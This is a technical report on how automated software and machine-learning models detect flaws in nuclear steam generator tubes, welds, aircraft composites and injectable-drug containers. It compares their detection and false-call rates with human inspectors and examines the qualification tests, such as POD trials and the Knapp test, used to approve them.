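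The tubesheet was harder for both the analysts and the program because Argonne's machine shop had expanded the tubes into their steel collars unevenly, which made the traces noisy. Near the top of the tubesheet, the program found nearly all the important flaws, but its false-call rate exceeded 30%. It did so much worse inside the tubesheet that the researchers switched off its rules for that region. Bobbin probes are generally unreliable there, so plants use rotating probes instead.

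### How written rules miss flaws

A rule can only detect damage whose signal its author expected. In the free span, almost all the missed flaws with large signals were intergranular attack, whose phase angles don't match the pattern for cracks or for ordinary loss of metal. The researchers found no settings that caught this damage reliably. They could have made the program report every peak above the voltage threshold, whatever its angle, but expected too many false calls. People also find intergranular attack difficult, but an analyst who sees a large, puzzling signal can ask for another test even if they can't name the damage. If a new form of corrosion appears in a generator, a program qualified only on older forms may miss it in every tube.

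Mislabelled landmarks can cause misses even when the rules are good. The program estimates position from the speed of the probe, which varies. A support may also have shifted, or someone may have entered the wrong direction of travel. If the landmarks are mislabelled as a result, the program applies free-span rules at a support plate, or the reverse. Plants analyse a tube manually when the software cannot find all its landmarks, but the software may also mislabel them without raising an error.

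Flaws can also fall into gaps between regions. Argonne set the program to ignore a short zone around each joint between test sections, because the tube ends there produced huge signals. In one tube, a small variation in probe speed put a real crack at the edge of that zone, and the basic setup missed it. Overlapping the regions helps prevent such misses but produces duplicate calls. The NRC study also suggests a display that shows which lengths of tube the rules cover.

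Noise hides flaws by overwhelming their signals and by leading analysts to raise thresholds. The program missed several free-span cracks in dented tubing because the dent's signal was much larger than the crack's. At one dented support plate, it reported the dent but missed a shallow crack in the same place.

Small changes in settings can greatly affect detection. In a test that imitated a noisier generator, the researchers raised one free-span threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 volts. The program then missed a corrosion crack that went about 78% of the way through the wall, because its signal measured only 0.59 volts. Ignoring any flaw with an estimated depth under 10% also reduced detection, because the program estimates depth from the phase angle, and a real crack can have a misleading angle. Combining the higher threshold with the depth limit reduced detection most. A program that passed its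 qualification with one group of settings may therefore perform noticeably worse with another.

Software may reject a signal that a person can plainly see because it fails one rule. One outer-surface crack in the free span was clear in the channel that the program used to measure it, but the program rejected it because its phase angle in a second channel was outside the permitted range. Software also needs a minimum voltage for reporting flaws, which it applies to every tube, whereas human analysts can report anything that looks like a flaw, whatever its voltage.

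Voltage readings also varied with the rule set. One signal near a support plate measured anywhere from 0.54 to 1.95 volts, depending on where each rule set started and stopped measuring. The NRC study says that plants that use voltage to decide whether a tube needs repair may have to adjust the software's measurements before doing so.

### The worn tube at Braidwood

At Unit 1 of the Braidwood plant in Illinois, software flagged a damaged tube three times before anyone acted, according to NRC's *Information Notice 2010-05* (2010). Exelon, the operator, used two independent teams, each with its own automated system, and analysts on both teams reviewed only the signals that the systems flagged.

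In 2009, the primary system flagged a distorted signal just above the tubesheet, and an analyst accepted it. A rotating probe measured the damage at 73% of the wall thickness, and the plant's rules required plugging at 40%. The tube held without leaking in a pressure test, and Exelon then plugged it. The likely cause was a loose object that Exelon had found in 2003 but could not remove. Exelon had plugged the tubes around the object, which seems to have later moved and rubbed against this tube.

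Older data showed that the wear had been there since 2006 and had been about as large in 2007 as in 2009. The primary system had flagged it both times, but an analyst had rejected the flag each time. The secondary system never reported a distorted signal there. It did report a possible loose part in 2006, but an analyst rejected that too. Exelon concluded that it should have plugged the tube in 2007. It mainly blamed a lack of rigour in the human review, with the secondary system's miss as a contributing cause.

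In those two inspections, one of the programs alone was more sensitive than the two programs and their reviewers together. Braidwood's tubes are Alloy 690 and have very little damage, so most flags that reach an analyst are false, and rejecting them is nearly always right. Reviewers get even more practice at rejecting flags when a setup gains sensitivity by making more false calls. The Argonne comparison could not measure this effect, because it scored the software's calls before anyone reviewed them.

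Exelon revised its instructions so that analysts had to check all available frequencies before dismissing a distorted signal near the top of the tubesheet. It added the case to its training and testing, and reexamined the secondary system's rules. The NRC notice also describes checking reviewers during an inspection by inserting data from a "Judas" tube, which has a known flaw, into the traces they are reading.

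A second reading can also miss cracks. At Comanche Peak 1 in Texas, both the primary and the secondary analysis missed several free-span cracks during a 2002 outage to trace a leak. According to Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data*, the NRC said the cracks were found "fortuitously", because the operator had done a more comprehensive examination than usual.

### What the industry requires before software can replace analysts

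US plants follow examination guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. The NRC study describes Revision 7 of the guidelines, under which software must pass two demonstrations. The vendor usually runs the general one, on a shared database of known types of damage. For every category, the program must show a detection probability of at least 80% with 90% confidence. This is a modest requirement, since a program that found 11 flaws out of 11 would meet it. Testers record false calls, but a program cannot fail because of them, however many it makes.

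The other demonstration is specific to the plant and uses signals from damage that the plant already has or might develop, given its design and the history of similar generators. This test matters because settings that pass on the shared database may not suit the noise in a particular generator. In this demonstration, the plant may take false calls into account. If an analyst later changes the settings, a second qualified analyst must independently review and approve the change.

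Revision 7 adds conditions for plants that replace both teams of analysts with software. The two programs have to use different kinds of algorithm, so products from two vendors may not count as independent if they detect flaws in similar ways. Revision 7 also recommends that at least one team of people review how the programs have characterised the signals.

The NRC study goes further and argues that analysts should take part in the reading itself, or at least oversee the software, especially where software replaces both teams. Analysts can settle disagreements between two programs or between overlapping rule sets. They may also notice odd signals that no rule covers, but only if they see traces that the software has passed. Seeing those traces matters because two programs with different algorithms may still both miss a new kind of damage if neither program's designers had examples of it.

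Later guidelines seem to allow more consolidation. In a 2023 product sheet, Framatome describes its AIDA system as compliant with EPRI's Revision 8 for "multiple algorithm single integrated automated analysis", meaning one system that contains several methods. AIDA has four methods for bobbin data and, according to the company, repeats calibration and the landmark search as well as detection. This would protect against some of the failures Argonne described, but how much depends on how often the methods miss the same flaws. The sheet gives no figures for detection or false calls.

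### Time, crews and newer tools

Framatome says plants have used AIDA more than 150 times, at over 57 nuclear units, in 19 years. It claims that the system analyses a tube in one to two seconds and typically needs a third of the crew that manual analysis needs. At that speed, 10,000 tubes would take about three to six hours. Collecting the data takes much longer, because Argonne's probe travelled at about half a metre per second and would need nearly 40 seconds for a 20-metre tube. Once analysis is that fast, making it faster barely shortens a shutdown, and the larger saving is probably in staff. The Argonne study measured neither time nor cost, so it can't confirm Framatome's crew figure.

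Some of the delay that automation removes comes from sending data off site rather than from analysing it. NS Energy's *How automated eddy current workflows increase heat exchanger inspection efficiency* describes a refinery in Southeast Asia where the final report used to arrive 10 to 14 days after the crew collected the data. Managers sent the data away because they thought their staff lacked the experience to analyse it. Analysing it on site would save much of that time, whether a program or a visiting expert did the work.

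Newer array probes strengthen the case for automation because they carry many small coils and produce far more data per tube than a bobbin probe. According to the NRC study, their wider use was expected to depend on automated analysis. AIDA already analyzes array data along the full length of a tube. It also compares each tube with its own earlier inspections, a feature that Zetec was promoting for its software by 2016. This comparison could catch damage that fits no rule, as long as the damage changes the trace. It would have been less help at Braidwood between 2007 and 2009, when the signal stayed about the same size.

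Learned models have entered nuclear inspection through ultrasonic testing. EPRI (2026) describes a tool for scans of the places where tubes pass through a reactor's lid. An analyst has to review the equivalent of four miles of data for each lid, according to EPRI Journal (2025). The tool searches all the data and flags suspicious regions, and an analyst makes the final decision about each one.

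## Ultrasonic inspection of welds and composites: learned models against inspectors

Eddy-current testing works well on thin tube walls, but finding a crack deep in a thick weld or a gap between the layers of a carbon-fibre wing usually takes ultrasound. Hand-written rules work reasonably well for steam generator tubes but much worse on noisy ultrasonic scans of welds, so learned models can help more there.

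### From echoes to images

An ultrasonic probe sends a pulse of sound into the part and converts the returning echoes into a voltage. A plot of that voltage against time is an A-scan. Later echoes have travelled further, so the plot shows how far away each reflecting surface is. As the probe moves along the part, the instrument places the A-scans side by side and shows signal strength as brightness to form a B-scan, a picture of a slice through the part. A C-scan is a view from above that usually shows only the strongest echo at each position within a chosen time window, called a gate. The gate excludes the large reflections from the front and back surfaces. A phased-array probe contains many small elements, and firing them with slightly different delays steers and focuses the beam.

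In a material that produces little noise, a threshold on echo strength can separate flaws from background. Welds in austenitic stainless steel, which is common in nuclear piping, are noisy because their coarse grains carry sound differently in different directions and send back echoes. A threshold low enough to catch a small crack would also flag echoes from many of the grains. Inspectors instead look at how an echo changes as the probe moves and whether it forms a pattern across neighbouring A-scans. Most earlier networks had judged A-scans one at a time, so Virkkunen and colleagues gave theirs a whole B-scan made of 454 A-scans.

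### Twenty thousand images from three cracks

Training a network takes thousands of examples. Real cracked welds from nuclear plants are scarce and may be radioactive, and making realistic copies is slow and expensive. Virkkunen and colleagues had three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, which the Finnish company Trueflaw had made by thermal fatigue near the root of a weld in a stainless steel pipe.

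The researchers scanned the pipe and compared each crack's signal, point by point, with a crack-free stretch of the same weld, which let them extract the crack signals and leave a clean scan. They then implanted the signals at new positions, weakening some to represent smaller cracks, and generated 20,000 images for training and validation. They also copied patches of crack-free weld from one place to another, because the network might otherwise have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the cracks.

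Implanting places the same crack against many backgrounds, which is useful because a crack can be obvious in one place and nearly invisible in another. But it cannot supply kinds of crack that nobody has scanned. It also treats a small crack as a fainter copy of a large one, though a real small crack may also differ in shape. Trueflaw sells the implanting software and contributed the implanted data and the initial network, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

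### The network and the inspectors

The researchers generated 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. Three experienced inspectors from VTT, the Finnish research centre where most of the researchers worked, practised on similar images and then marked the cracks they saw on a screen. The researchers scored each crack as a hit or a miss and fitted the usual POD curve to the results.

| Reader | Crack size found with 90% probability, at 95% confidence | False calls |
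|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Network | 0.9 mm (smallest crack in the test) | 0 |

The network found every crack, so there were no misses from which to fit a curve. Its 0.9 mm figure is the size of the smallest crack it was shown. To fit a curve, the researchers added 30 imaginary misses of zero-sized cracks to every reader's results, which slightly improved the inspectors' figures. Inspector 2 made more than four false calls per image, so some of their hits were probably luck.

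Other people had done better on images made from the same three cracks. In an earlier experiment, nine people on an advanced ultrasonic course each read 150 images, and the researchers excluded one reader for making too many false calls. Most of the other eight achieved between 1 and 2.5 mm with fewer than 30 false calls, and the best achieved 1 mm with fewer than 20. The network still did better, but its lead over a good inspector was much smaller than it appears in the table.

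The tasks also differed. People had to mark where each crack was, while the network gave one result for the whole image, so it could make at most one false call on each of the 114 sound images. It made none, which is a good result, but a network with a true false-call rate of 2.6% would also make none about one time in twenty.

A more serious limitation is that the test cracks were altered copies of the three cracks in the training data, in the same weld and recorded with the same probe. Virkkunen and colleagues describe the performance as superhuman but do not expect the network to work on cracks in general without further training. Their experiment shows that a network can pick known crack signals out of weld noise better than trained people can, but it could not show whether the network would find a crack other than those three.

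### New flaws and unfamiliar specimens

Trueflaw went on to sell a trained system called Box. Two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge, evaluated it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on dissimilar metal welds, which join pipes and nozzles made of different alloys. The test specimens belonged to Pacific Northwest, and most had thermal fatigue cracks. Their flaws were not in Box's training data, but staff scanned the specimens by the same procedure used to collect that data.

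Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40 (95% interval 81% to 99%). Only 44% of its flags were correct, which implies about 47 false calls. It also flagged some flaws more than once. The false-call count excludes these repeats, but an analyst would still have to look at them.

Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that a newer version, from mid-2025, found every flaw but made more false calls than its predecessor. The model may have improved, or it may only have had a lower threshold. The 2019 experiment had high sensitivity and no false calls. On new flaws, sensitivity has mostly remained high, but there have been false calls.

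Elen and colleagues also trained small networks of their own to test how well learning transfers between specimens. They trained one network on scans of a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on images from a pipe section with three fatigue cracks. It flagged none of the 128 images that contained a crack and passed all 352 that did not, giving an accuracy of 73%.

A network trained on the same plate did far better on another pipe section, finding 262 of 270 flawed images (97%) with no false calls. That section contained saw cuts as well as fatigue cracks, but the network missed only eight images, so it must have recognised many of the fatigue cracks too. The type of flaw therefore cannot fully explain the earlier failure. An engineer who tested only the second pipe would have concluded that the training transferred well.

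The choice of model also mattered. On that second pipe section, an anomaly detector found all but one of the flawed images but flagged 56% of the sound ones as flawed. Varying the training data by shifting images sideways, changing their brightness and adding noise raised the range of AUROC scores for anomaly detection from roughly 0.6–0.98 to 0.97–0.999. Such changes make a network less sensitive to differences in probe position and signal strength, but they don't introduce a new type of flaw or material.

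### Three models on aircraft composites

Carbon-fibre composite panels consist of many thin layers, and manufacturing can leave gaps, pores or foreign objects between them. In *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) studied how a person and several models might divide the work of reading the ultrasonic data. Most of the researchers work at the University of Strathclyde. The aircraft manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems helped pay for the research and made the two test panels.

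They describe five levels of automation:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Reads all the data and decides |
| 1 | Highlights suspicious areas | Still reads all the data and decides |
| 2 | Two models read the data, and detections they agree on stand | Settles the disagreements |
| 3 | A third model settles the disagreements | Supervises and can overrule |
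| 4 | A single model decides everything | Nothing |

A robot arm rolled a phased-array probe over the two panels, one with 24 artificial defects and the other with 12. Most or all of the defects were small pieces of non-stick plastic sealed between the layers.

The first of the three models, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild B-scans of sound material. It flags any B-scan whose reconstruction error is more than 50% above the median for the whole scan, a threshold that assumes most of the panel is sound. The second, an object detector trained on simulated data, draws boxes around defects in the C-scan. The third works through the full three-dimensional data, predicting each value from the ones before it and marking points that differ too much from the prediction. It takes several minutes per panel, so at Level 3 it examines only the areas where the other two disagree.

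Tunukovic and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall, another name for sensitivity. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of defects found, FP the number of false calls and FN the number of misses. On the smaller set of defects, the three-dimensional model found all 12 and made 5 false calls, so its F1 was 24/29, or 0.828. The three models together found every defect in both panels and made no false calls, so their combined F1 was 1.

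The reported improvement of "up to 17.2 %" is the difference between the combination's score of 1 and the weakest single result, 0.828. The object detector, a stronger baseline, found all 36 defects by itself with two false calls on each panel. It scored 0.960 and 0.923 and took less than a second for both panels together. On these panels, adding the other two models only removed those four false calls.

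F1 is also an odd score for safety inspection because it counts a miss and a false call as equally bad. A reader who missed 3 of the 12 defects and made no false calls would score 0.857, which is higher than the score of the model that found all 12.

At Level 2, a person would have had to settle 14 disagreements, 3 over real defects and 11 over false calls. That is little work, and it keeps the doubtful cases under human control. At Levels 2 and 3, however, nobody checks an area that neither of the first two models has flagged. Those two models are less independent than they seem, because the same program removes the echo from the panel's back surface before either model receives the data. This can also remove the signal from a defect close to that surface. The autoencoder missed two such defects, and the object detector found them only because a weak trace remained. Level 3 adds another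 risk, since the third model can reject a real defect that only one of the others has found.

The complete Level 3 analysis took 94.03 seconds for one panel and 57.01 for the other. These times cover only running the models, and nobody timed an inspector on the same panels. Tunukovic and colleagues say that a robot takes about 40 minutes to scan the wing cover of a midsize aircraft. An inspector then needs about another 40 minutes to analyse the scan if the cover is clean, and at least an hour more if there are defects to examine and write up. Nearly instant analysis would about halve the total time for a clean cover. It would save more time on a defective one, though a person would still have to check and report the defects.

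The accuracy results also include no comparison with human inspectors, and the defects were easier to define than many natural ones. Porosity, a scatter of tiny bubbles, often shows up as a weaker echo from the back surface, but the software removes that part of the signal. Tunukovic and colleagues say that natural defects such as porosity still need to be tested.

### Why 29 hits in 29 trials

The smallest test that can show a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence uses 29 flaws of about the same size, and the reader has to find them all.

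Suppose the reader's true chance of finding each flaw is exactly 90% and the trials are independent. The chance of two hits in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance of 29 in a row is

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

A reader who detects fewer than 90% of flaws would be even less likely to pass. If readers with detection rates of 90% or lower pass less than 5% of the time, a pass shows with at least 95% confidence that a reader's rate is above 90%. Twenty-eight flaws are slightly too few, because a reader with a 90% rate would detect all of them with probability 0.9^28, or about 0.052.

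A single miss means starting again with a larger test, and a plan that allows one miss needs 46 flaws. Stricter targets quickly become impractical, since even without any misses, showing 95% detection takes 59 flaws and showing 99% takes 299. The test also fails many good readers, because one who finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. Since the test contains only flaws, measuring false calls requires a separate trial on sound material.

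The calculation assumes that the 29 flaws are independent samples of the flaws that matter. Implanted data can easily break this assumption. Virkkunen and colleagues' network found all 86 cracks in its test, which would demonstrate a detection probability of more than 96% if the cracks were independent, but all 86 came from three originals. In the extreme case where a network recognises either every version of a crack or none, the test amounts to three hits in three trials, and a network that recognised only 37% of cracks would pass it one time in twenty. Because the copies differed in strength and background, the test is equivalent to somewhere between three and 86 independent trials, but generating more copies does not show how many.

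Vendors can also easily submit one version of a learned model after another for testing. A model with a true detection probability of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-flaw test by luck. If a vendor submitted ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one would pass would be 38%. Reusing the same test flaws would also let developers gradually adapt the model to them.

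### Qualifying a learned model

Nuclear plants can rarely afford 29 realistic test flaws for every combination of crack, weld and probe. The European nuclear industry's inspection network, ENIQ, publishes the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), which accepts that statistical proof of this kind is often impractical. Qualification in Europe instead combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written case based on physics, computer models, laboratory work and field experience.

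The plant operator first specifies which defects the inspection must find. An independent qualification body then assesses the justification and decides which trials it needs. ENIQ prefers open trials, in which the flaws are known, for testing the equipment and procedure. It recommends testing people separately, and blind trials, in which the flaws are secret, are a realistic way to do that. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, explain that the outcome of qualification is generally a statement about whether there is high confidence in the inspection, rather than a measured probability.

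Engineers can use a few test flaws to represent many. If a procedure finds the crack whose size, angle and position make it hardest to detect, they can argue that it will also find cracks that reflect more sound. This argument works for a rule based on echo strength, and fairly well for a trained inspector. It is weaker for a neural network, because nobody can show from the network's weights that a stronger echo will always get a higher score. A network may miss an obvious crack because nothing in its training data looked similar.

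In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ therefore expects the case for a learned model to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. It keeps physically difficult flaws in the trials but suggests that flaw types under-represented in the training data may also count as worst cases. Developers must describe their training data and disclose any simulated or implanted signals. One blind trial, on data not used to build the model, replaces the usual open and blind trials. The qualification body may require the model to find every flaw at or above the target size.

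The model must also be frozen, meaning it stops learning before the trial and gives the same output for the same data afterwards. A vendor can train a new version in the background, but that version needs its own qualification before use in an inspection.

What the trial has to cover depends on how the model is used. If people read only the areas that it flags, the qualification has to concentrate on detection, because no one checks the rest for flaws. If the model works alone, the qualification has to cover everything, including the position, type and size of each flaw. ENIQ considers exempting a model that only provides a second reading after a full human analysis, but decides against it because the model's results might influence people.

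ENIQ also recommends monitoring the false-call rate during use. Inspections offer far more chances for false calls than for misses, so ENIQ expects extra false calls to be the first sign that a model is performing poorly on unfamiliar data. However, the network that Elen and colleagues trained on saw cuts missed every image of a crack and made no false calls, so monitoring that rate would not have revealed the problem. Scanning a known flaw with the plant's own probe would have been a better check.

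The same result is a reason for some caution about ENIQ's expectation that performance in the trial will "carry on unaltered" in the real inspection. Freezing a model keeps it from changing, but the probe, the weld and the cracks can still differ from those in the trial.

### The first qualified use, and American rules

Materials Evaluation's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* (2025) reports that machine learning was first used to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection on 3 June 2025, at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden. Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system, which screens scans of the tube openings in the reactor's lid.

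EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes how the plant's owner, Vattenfall, qualified it. The developers had trained the model on scans of cancelled or decommissioned components, with implanted flaws added. EPRI shipped test specimens from the United States because Ringhals had none. The model first had to find every known flaw in the blind specimens. Analysts then took their own test, with the flagged areas marked and all the data available, and all of them passed. This result supports using the model and analysts together, but the article omits the numbers of flaws and false calls, and EPRI helped to develop the tool.

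During the first of two consecutive shutdowns, the analysts did not trust the model and checked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and they relied on it from the start of the second shutdown. A few days of agreement on data mostly free of flaws is weak evidence of how often the model misses flaws, and the blind trial is better.

The model could save a lot of analysis time. A lid has 60 to 80 of these openings, and a Pacific Northwest report put the analysis of each at about 90 minutes, or 90 to 120 hours per lid. In field trials the model flagged about 3% of the data. EPRI says one utility cut the analysis from several days to under three hours. According to Leif Esp, an EPRI programme manager cited in EPRI Journal, the model also shortened the examination at Ringhals, though the article gives no figure.

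American plants qualify ultrasonic procedures and people through performance demonstrations, which require finding flaws in test specimens. Utilities began funding EPRI's demonstration programme in 1991, and the first qualifications followed in 1994, according to EPRI Journal (2026). Federal rules have set specific inspection and qualification requirements for reactor lids since August 2017, according to a presentation published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022). Elen and colleagues judged in June 2025 that learned models were nearly able to pass the demonstration for lids. Their results suggest that false calls are the larger obstacle for dissimilar metal welds.

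The United States was still working out how to test such models in early 2026. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes an NRC group that looked for gaps in the existing rules. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists documents for a January 2026 meeting with industry, including one on developing a qualification protocol for AI and another on virtual flaws. *Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Nondestructive Examination of Welding Defects* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Jacob, 2022) had already identified a need for shared test data, which would make results easier to compare. Pacific Northwest also plans to retrain models on dissimilar metal welds to find out whether each plant needs its own version.

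### Who answers for the result

People and organisations remain responsible for an inspection even when it uses a qualified model. Under the European methodology, the qualification body certifies the inspection, the regulator decides whether to approve it, and the plant operator remains responsible for its adequacy. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which also covers ships and offshore structures, likewise leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and organisations.

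Regulators have so far supported uses that keep an analyst involved, according to EPRI Journal, and analysis without human review would need much more evidence and changes to the rules. But an analyst can be involved and still not see most of the data. If the model flags 3% and the analyst reads only that, the analyst also signs off on the 97% that only the software has examined. Confidence in the results for that 97% comes almost entirely from the qualification trial, so the operator needs to know how many different flaws the trial contained and whether they resembled the ones that could occur in its own plant.

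## Injectable medicines: the test a machine must pass to replace inspectors

Drug manufacturers can usually afford enough realistic flaws for a statistical test of an inspection system, which nuclear plants rarely can, because a vial with a known particle in it is cheap to make and inspectors can examine it repeatedly. Since 1980 the industry has had a standard trial, the Knapp test, to decide whether a machine may replace its inspectors.

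### Why and how manufacturers inspect every container

A glass fragment or textile fibre in an injection can cause inflammation or a blood clot, according to Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024) in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*. A cracked vial may no longer be sterile. Manufacturers inspect every container because defective ones are scattered through a batch, and checking a sample would miss most of them. Official standards require injections to be "practically" or "essentially" free of visible particles, since nobody can make them completely free.

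*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an industry guide by Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), describes manual, semi-automated and automated inspection. In manual inspection, a person gently turns each container to set any particles moving, then looks at it for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. The guide recommends a break after every 30 minutes and no more than four hours of inspection in total. At ten seconds per container, one person can inspect at most 1,440 containers in four hours, so a batch of 100,000 would take about 70 person-days.

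In semi-automated inspection, a machine carries the containers past a person and rotates them under brighter light, often behind a magnifying lens. The person still makes every decision. The work takes more concentration, so people typically need breaks sooner.

In automated inspection, cameras photograph each container and software determines whether to eject it. The machine that Jambon and colleagues tested spins a vial, takes 40 pictures in succession and detects anything that moves between them. This helps distinguish particles from scratches on the glass, which stay in place. Air bubbles also move, and software often misclassifies them as particles.

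### How the Knapp test works

The same inspector may reject a vial at one viewing and pass it at the next, because a particle can sink out of sight or catch the light for only a moment. *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection* (Knapp, 1999) describes a 1940 court case between Bristol Labs and the US Food and Drug Administration, which had accused the company of selling contaminated ampoules. On the witness stand, the inspector who had reported the contamination could not tell the good ampoules from the bad, and the court dismissed the case.

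Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner therefore gave each container a probability of rejection instead of calling it good or bad. They developed the method at the drug company Schering-Plough, which wanted to use a semi-automated system to clear a backlog of a life-saving antibiotic.

A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma ran the test at its French plant. In the test kit, 10% of the containers held particles of glass, steel, rubber, plastic or fibre in several sizes, and the rest were sound. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per container. The share of rejections determined the container's zone:

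| Rejected by people | Zone |
|---|---|
| Less than 30% of the time | Accept |
| 30% to less than 70% | Grey |
| 70% or more | Reject |

The machine then inspected the kit 50 times. Only containers in the reject zone counted towards the result:

human average = sum of human rejection rates in the reject zone / number of containers in the zone

machine average = sum of machine rejection rates for the same containers / number of containers in the zone

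The machine passes if its average is at least as high as the human average. Suppose the reject zone holds just three containers:

| Container | People reject it | Machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% |
| B | 80% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 60% |
| Average | 80% | 82% |

The machine passes even though it misses container C 40% of the time, compared with 10% for people. Whether patients would be safer depends on which defects the factory produces. If defects like those in A, B and C are equally common, the machine removes slightly more defective containers than people do. If half the defects resemble C and a quarter each resemble A and B, people remove about 83% of defective containers and the machine about 76%.

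Posset and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people and machines separately for each category of defect. The machine would fail on fibres if C contained a fibre and the other two contained glass, but it would still pass if all three contained glass, because the guide does not require a comparison for each container.

Another limitation is that the test treats human performance as ground truth. The kit's makers know which containers hold particles, but the test counts only the containers whose particles inspectors usually notice. A fragment that people notice 65% of the time has no effect on the result, even if the machine never detects it. Posset and colleagues include the same 70% figure in their definition of a visible particle. That makes sense for a standard about visible particles, but a glass fragment is no safer in a brown vial, where it is harder to see. Fewer brown vials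 reach the reject zone, so the test covers only their more obvious defects.

LEO Pharma's pass rule also does not count false calls, which drug manufacturers call false rejects. A machine that ejected every container would score 100%. Knapp intended the method to measure the cost of false rejects as well, and a manufacturer needs both figures to judge a machine.

A machine can also reject a defective container for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contained harmless bubbles, so staff checked the saved images to see whether the machine had reacted to the particle or to a bubble. Running the kit 50 times past several cameras produced about 4,000 image sequences, which took a long time to check.

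### How many inspections are enough

To reduce that work, LEO Pharma looked for a way to justify fewer runs. Knapp and Abramson (1990) had extended the test to the Japanese machines that many manufacturers used, and their work also produced tables for calculating the number of runs:

runs = N / number of containers in the reject zone

The constant N depends on the human average and the average expected from the machine. If both are 88%, N is 914, so a kit with 80 containers in the reject zone needs 12 runs, and a kit with 30 such containers needs 31 runs.

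Either way, the machine makes just over 900 inspections of defective containers. The formula therefore treats inspecting the same container again as a substitute for inspecting a new one. That is reasonable when results vary from one run to the next, but a machine that cannot detect a particular fibre may miss it in all 31 runs. The larger kit provides better evidence because it contains more distinct defects.

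Chance can also make the test slightly too hard for the machine. Some containers enter the reject zone because inspectors happened to reject them unusually often, which inflates the human average. A container that people would reject 65% of the time in the long run has about a 28% chance of reaching 70% in 50 independent viewings. Posset and colleagues ask for statistical equivalence, which leaves some room for chance. LEO Pharma required the machine's average to match or exceed the human one.

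### Machines compared with people

In Jambon and colleagues' experiment at a hospital pharmacy in Lyon, three technicians did far better than an €88,000 automated machine. The technicians inspected 16 vials, ten of them defective, once by hand and once with a semi-automated device. The machine inspected each vial 30 times.

| | Manual | Semi-automated | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, 50 mL vials | 0% | 0% | 23% |
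| Defects missed, 10 mL vials | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| False rejects, 50 mL vials | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| False rejects, 10 mL vials | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Time for 24 vials | 5 min | 3 min | 8 min |
| Equipment cost | €6,000 | €20,000 | €88,000 |

In the larger vials, the machine's average result hid a weakness in detecting fibres, the most common defect in the pharmacy's own production. The machine found every glass and stopper fragment in these vials, but it missed one vial with fibres 43% of the time and another 70% of the time. In the smaller vials, it never found the glass or stopper fragments.

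The technicians had an advantage because they had trained on the collection the test vials came from. Ten defective vials are also too few to show that people find every defect. Neither point can explain errors as large as the machine's, but it was a bench-top device that handled one vial at a time, so its results provide little evidence about the machines on factory production lines.

The machine's slowness matters less than it appears from the table. The pharmacy has people inspect each vial twice but the machine only once, so the machine would take slightly less time than two manual inspections, though still more than two semi-automated ones. Five of the pharmacy's batches contained between 229 and 544 vials, and one person could inspect a batch that size by hand in less than two hours per round. An expensive machine makes more sense for a factory that would otherwise need 70 person-days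 to inspect each batch.

Learned models might reduce both kinds of error. In *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products*, Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues (2023) report that these models have detected more defects and made fewer false rejects than conventional inspection software. Manufacturers can often add them to existing machines with few hardware changes. The team included staff from drug companies and from firms that sell inspection technology, so some members had a commercial interest. The reported improvement is also over conventional software, which a learned model could beat without matching human inspectors.

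Few studies directly compare the speed of machines and human inspectors. *HOG-SVM Impurity Detection Method for Chinese Liquor (Baijiu)* reports that a learned classifier took about 0.5 seconds per bottle, compared with 3.2 seconds for workers. Vials may take longer, because inspectors look for much smaller particles and spend more time on each container.

False rejects can cancel much of the saving. In a conference presentation published by the Parenteral Drug Association (PDA, 2024), a manufacturer reported unexpectedly many false rejects in real production and could not fix the problem until it had data from about 30 batches. Variation in materials was part of the cause, and a test kit contains only a limited range of sound containers. However, some false rejects do contain particles. According to *Automated Visual Inspection*, machines can detect much smaller particles than people can,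 so they eject containers that a human inspector would call good.

### Checks during production

Passing the Knapp test shows how a machine performed on one kit at one time. Posset and colleagues therefore recommend running a smaller test kit before and after every batch. This kit may contain only obvious defects, such as large particles and cracked or empty containers. It would reveal a broken camera or a misaligned lamp, but perhaps not a gradual loss of sensitivity to small fibres. The guide also recommends requalifying the machine every year, or at least every two years.

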